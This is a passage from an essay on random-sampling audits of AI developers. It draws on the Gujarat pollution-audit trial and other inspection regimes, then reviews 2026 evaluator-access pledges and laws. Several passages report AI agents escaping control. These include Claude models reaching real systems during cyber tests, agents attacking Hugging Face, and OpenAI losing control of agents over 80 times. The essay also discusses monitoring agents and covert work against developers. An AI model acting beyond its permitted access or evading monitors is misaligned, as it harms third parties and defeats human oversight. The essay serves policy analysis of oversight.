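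Each year, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no audit. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were among those that didn't file under the old system. Random checks of the reports can't reveal what happened at a plant that filed none, just as a fair draw can't select an item that the developer left off its list.

### What the plants did about pollution

Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the comparison plants. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and air pollution hardly changed. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give reasons to think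 the extreme readings were real.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants were the ones that cleaned up, because the regulator responded much more harshly to extreme pollution. When its inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, more than 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. For pollution up to one and a half times the limit, less than 10% of responses were that severe, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

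Similarly, an honest probe report on an AI system presumably leads to repairs if a regulator, a customer or the developer's own management will act on it, but may not otherwise.

### Which part of the reform worked

The trial introduced its changes together, so it can't show how much the announced 20% rate contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would keep getting work despite the spot checks. If nobody checked, auditors could keep the higher fee for themselves or hand part of it back to the plant.

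There is some evidence on the separate parts, though it doesn't come from random assignment. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. The bonus alone can't explain why the average auditor took real measurements, because doing so cost about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, and the gap between the highest and lowest pay was only 17,500. Auditors probably also feared losing their place in the scheme or their certificate.

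Another comparison helps to separate the effect of announcing checks from the effect of carrying them out. After the colleges made surprise visits to the plants that chose their own auditors, audit firms with a recently repeated reading became more accurate at those plants. At the reformed plants, where auditors already knew about the 20% rate, a recent check made no difference. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. They think the surprise visits taught auditors that a check was possible, which auditors at the reformed plants already knew.

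Applying the Gujarat reform to AI would bring new difficulties. A second team can repeat a pollution reading with the same instruments, but two competent red teams may find different flaws in the same system. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. The trial could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year, and far fewer organisations can test an advanced AI system in depth. Duflo and colleagues say that assignments may have to last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the colleges might collude with the auditors over a longer period.

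The Gujarat regulator is the closest match in these studies to the auditor in the running example, because it had to decide how far to rely on reports that the plants had paid for. It barely read them, which was sensible because it didn't believe them. The trial measured how auditors and plants responded to the reform, but it doesn't establish whether the regulator then relied on the better reports.

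### Nuclear inspections and airport patrols

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states don't divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. States agree in advance to the form of these inspections, which at some plants include random visits at short notice. At plants that make reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium, the operator may regularly declare its material before it knows whether an inspector will come, so it can't adjust the figures to suit the visit. At plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges, the agency can send inspectors into the production halls within hours of a request, a limited number of times a year.

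Under nuclear safeguards, the inspected state consents to the inspection policy, as a developer would, and benefits if others believe it. But nobody can measure how much diversion the inspections deter, because states aren't assigned inspection regimes at random and a successful diversion would stay hidden. Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, discovered after the 1991 Gulf War, relied largely on undeclared activities, so better sampling of its declared material would not have been enough to expose it.

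In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomise their road checkpoints and dog patrols. A team at the University of Southern California built it on a Stackelberg model, in which the police choose a strategy first and an attacker responds to it. The police don't publish their probabilities, but the model assumes that an attacker learns them by watching. Attacks on airports are too rare to measure whether the patrols work by counting them, so ARMOR's designers have had to evaluate it largely through simulations and the judgement of security staff.

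Patrols are also much easier to learn about by watching than AI releases are. Someone who watches a checkpoint every day for five months gets as many observations as an auditor would get in fifteen years from a company with ten releases a year.

### When the announcer can't punish or doesn't persist

Litschig and Zamboni review two cases in which checks had no lasting effect. In one, a trial in Ghana told health facilities that gave out mosquito nets that they would be audited, and that the programme might close if the audit found irregularities. The threat made no measurable difference. The auditor was a non-governmental organisation without an established record, which may have made the threat less convincing. But most facilities were already following the rules, so even a credible threat would have changed little.

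In an Indian state, a non-governmental organisation recorded whether nurses were present at randomly selected public clinics. Absences fell at first, but eighteen months after the programme began, it had become completely ineffective because its own administrators had undermined it. A developer's random audit policy faces a similar danger, since the managers who must release staff and delay launches for each audit can weaken the policy without announcing a change.

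## What AI developers and laws have promised so far

AI developers have made many promises about outside scrutiny, but none of their main pledges and agreements up to December 2026 appears to describe a random draw or state how likely anyone is to audit or probe a given release, training run or log. A developer may have published such a probability in a less prominent document. By contrast, Brazil's audit agency told mayors they faced a 25% chance of an audit, and auditors in Gujarat knew that colleges would repeat a random 20% of their readings.

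Developers have mostly promised access, which lets named outsiders work inside the company for a time. The effect on a sampling policy depends on when the outsiders see the draws. If they see them before deciding how deeply to inspect each release, the developer loses the benefit of sampling. Outsiders who see the draws only afterwards can confirm the sampling rate for an auditor who had to make that decision without seeing them.

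### The September pledges and Anthropic's terms

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to its systems, according to The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic follows its own safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the idea and promised OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

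A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this kind of access to METR, which would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

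These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for its evaluators. METR is in the highest, and the others get less access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.

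Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The Gujarat trial supports their concern, since auditors there reported far fewer violations when the plants chose and paid them. Anthropic lists independence as a requirement and says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

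### What OpenAI's assessors can examine

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months. OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
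| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks. No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's task comes closest to an audit by sampling. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR can sample saved versions of the model and records of its behaviour, and can set its own priorities within the selected run. But the agreement covers only that run, so the results are not evidence about other runs, however fairly METR samples.

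Apollo Research can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the pilot. This right helps outsiders because they can learn of a refusal even when the underlying evidence stays secret.

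As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first task on Amodei's list, and it is the task that matters most for a random audit policy, because someone has to confirm that the company carries out the probes it randomly selects.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they meet. Some of the critics have their own disputes with OpenAI. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued the company, and three former OpenAI safety researchers who call the programme a retreat had recently lost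 their jobs there. But the agreed terms support the main complaint, since the assessments last six weeks or four months rather than being permanent, and OpenAI limits whom the assessors can talk to.

OpenAI calls this a first phase. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. The prospect of further work gives both organizations a reason to protect their reputations.

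### Safety frameworks and full coverage

The developers' safety frameworks cover which dangers to test for in more detail than how often to test. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that since GPT-4 it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions before release. For GPT-5, outside teams tested abilities such as working alone for long periods, deceiving overseers and attacking computer systems. These tests supplement the ones OpenAI runs under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks.

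A promise of outside testing before every major launch would be easy to check, but it might not cover models that a company uses only internally. This gap matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 included one that OpenAI had not released.

Anthropic publishes risk reports and has outside organisations review parts of them. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic didn't publish, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. By early November, METR had also reviewed two sections of the August report.

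Nobody appears to pick the sections for review at random. Matching each section to a reviewer with the right expertise makes sense, but people who know their section won't get an outside review have less reason to be careful. Anthropic could reduce this problem by picking one extra section at random for outside review after finishing each report.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Such a statement lets readers judge how much the redacted material matters without seeing it.

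OpenAI has also said it aims to monitor all tool-connected workloads, meaning every job in which a model can act through other software. Monitoring every workload would leave no random selection to manipulate. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes.

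A monitor that covers every job can still miss problems, and random sampling is a good way to estimate how often. Suppose the monitor flags nothing in a million runs and experts then examine 3,000 of them at random. If the experts find no problems either, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than one run in a thousand contains a problem the experts would have recognised. A developer could therefore promise to monitor every job automatically and have experts review a random sample at a published rate.

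### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's summary, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

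The accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and publish. Anthropic mentioned the accord when announcing METR's employee-like access, and OpenAI did so when announcing its short pilots. If both arrangements satisfy the accord, it sets few requirements for the length or depth of an audit. Auditors also cannot use it to estimate how often a signatory will test its releases.

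### Promises that changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause if the necessary safeguards were missing. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company is no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else releases one first.

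Anthropic defended dropping the pledge by arguing that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and safety roadmaps. Many outsiders see the change as a broken commitment, and some have concluded that safety promises by AI companies are worthless.

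That conclusion goes too far. Anthropic announced the change openly, so anyone relying on the pledge could stop, and it went on to produce a risk report in August. Keeping the pledge to pause could have lost Anthropic much of its business, while a report takes some staff time. This small amount of evidence suggests that a promise is more likely to last when keeping it is less of a burden. A promise to probe 60% of releases would probably be easy to keep in ordinary weeks but hard when a competitor was about to launch.

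An open withdrawal also harms the auditor much less than a secret one, because the auditor can return to full audits at once. Full audits burden the developer too, so a developer under pressure has a reason to keep the announcement in place and secretly drop the probes.

In the second case, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards to measure their abilities, and a configuration error in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports, based on Anthropic's account of 31 August, that Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and later resumed them under new controls.

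The company had a good reason to stop here, because continuing could have harmed others. A strict promise to carry out every probe would have been dangerous. But if a developer can suspend probes whenever it judges them unsafe, it also has an excuse for skipping them. A sampling policy could deal with this by holding back any release whose probe the developer has suspended. Suspending a probe would then not save the developer any time, so it would have less reason to misuse the exception.

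### Laws with penalties

Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors could use these to check a published sampling rate each year, but a company with ten releases a year makes only ten draws between audits. That is too few to distinguish a 60% rate from a 50% rate, so the auditor would also have to inspect how the company made each draw. The audits would help most if they covered the company's compliance with its own published policies.

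California's registry of auditors could help outsiders identify an auditor and hold it to account. But if developers can still choose freely among those registered, lenient auditors may keep attracting work, as they did in Gujarat.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies more directly to announcements. As enacted in 2025, it requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

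The EU's AI Act has given the European Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to its requests.

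The Act also requires providers of models with systemic risks to carry out and document adversarial testing. A developer that announced it would test only 60% of these models would come close to admitting that it planned to break the law. In Europe, a random policy is therefore safer if it adds to the required tests, for example by selecting minor updates or agent logs for deeper review.

The main promises and laws compare as follows.

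| Promise or law | Sampling rate | Who selects what to examine | Outside check | Can the developer withdraw or change it? | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's access for METR | None | No draw; METR has wide access | METR publishes and can contest redactions | Yes | Reputation |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | None | OpenAI agrees a scope with each assessor | Assessors publish part of their findings | Yes; the pilots are also short | Reputation |
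| OpenAI's monitoring aim | 100%, as an aim | No selection needed | Needs inside access | Yes | Reputation |
| Anthropic's risk reports | None | No draw | Outsiders review some sections | Yes | Reputation |
| White House accord | None | Each company makes its own arrangements | Depends on the company | Yes | Reputation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits from 2028 | No draw | Independent auditor | No | Breach of state law |
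| California SB 53 | None required | Developer, in its framework | Attorney general | It can change the framework but must publish the change | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | None | The Commission chooses when to evaluate | The Commission or its experts | No | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

"Reputation" is the direct cost of abandoning a voluntary promise. A developer that lied about keeping one could also face legal action.

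### Whether a published rate would have to be true

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in a case that tests whether general assurances about safety can create legal liability. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. The case relies partly on a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

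OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also pointed to its published technical reports and stronger safeguards. The state's claims are still allegations, and a court may decide that the assurances were too general to mislead anyone.

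A stated sampling rate would be easier to judge than a claim of "constant oversight", whose meaning is open to dispute. If a company said it had probed 60% of last year's releases but had probed 20%, the statement would be false, and both SB 53 and the law against fraudulent practices could apply. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into AI developers.

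Laws such as SB 53 can more easily punish a developer for lying about its audit policy than make it keep the policy. A developer that announces a 60% audit rate and openly lowers it to 20% before the next release hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. If the rate was part of its framework, SB 53 would require it to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but the developer could ship a release before the auditor hears of the change.

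The penalties may also be too small. In the California case, the state is seeking $2,500 per violation, court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. Suppose a probe costs $200,000 and one in ten skipped probes is discovered. By the penalty condition derived earlier, the developer must expect to lose at least $2 million per discovery to be deterred. If each skipped probe counted as one violation, neither $2,500 nor the $1 million maximum under SB 53 would be enough. If a court instead counted each misled customer as a violation, 800 customers at $2,500 each would reach the threshold.

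The state would also need evidence, and records from a fair-draw protocol would help supply it. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, company blog posts and redacted messages, although it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Under laws against false statements, a precise audit rate exposes a developer to more legal risk than a vague promise of "deep access", so a cautious company may prefer not to publish one. A rule requiring every large developer to publish a rate would remove the advantage of staying vague, even if each company could choose its own rate. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei proposed a minimum set of principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Such legislation could include a duty to publish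 an audit rate.
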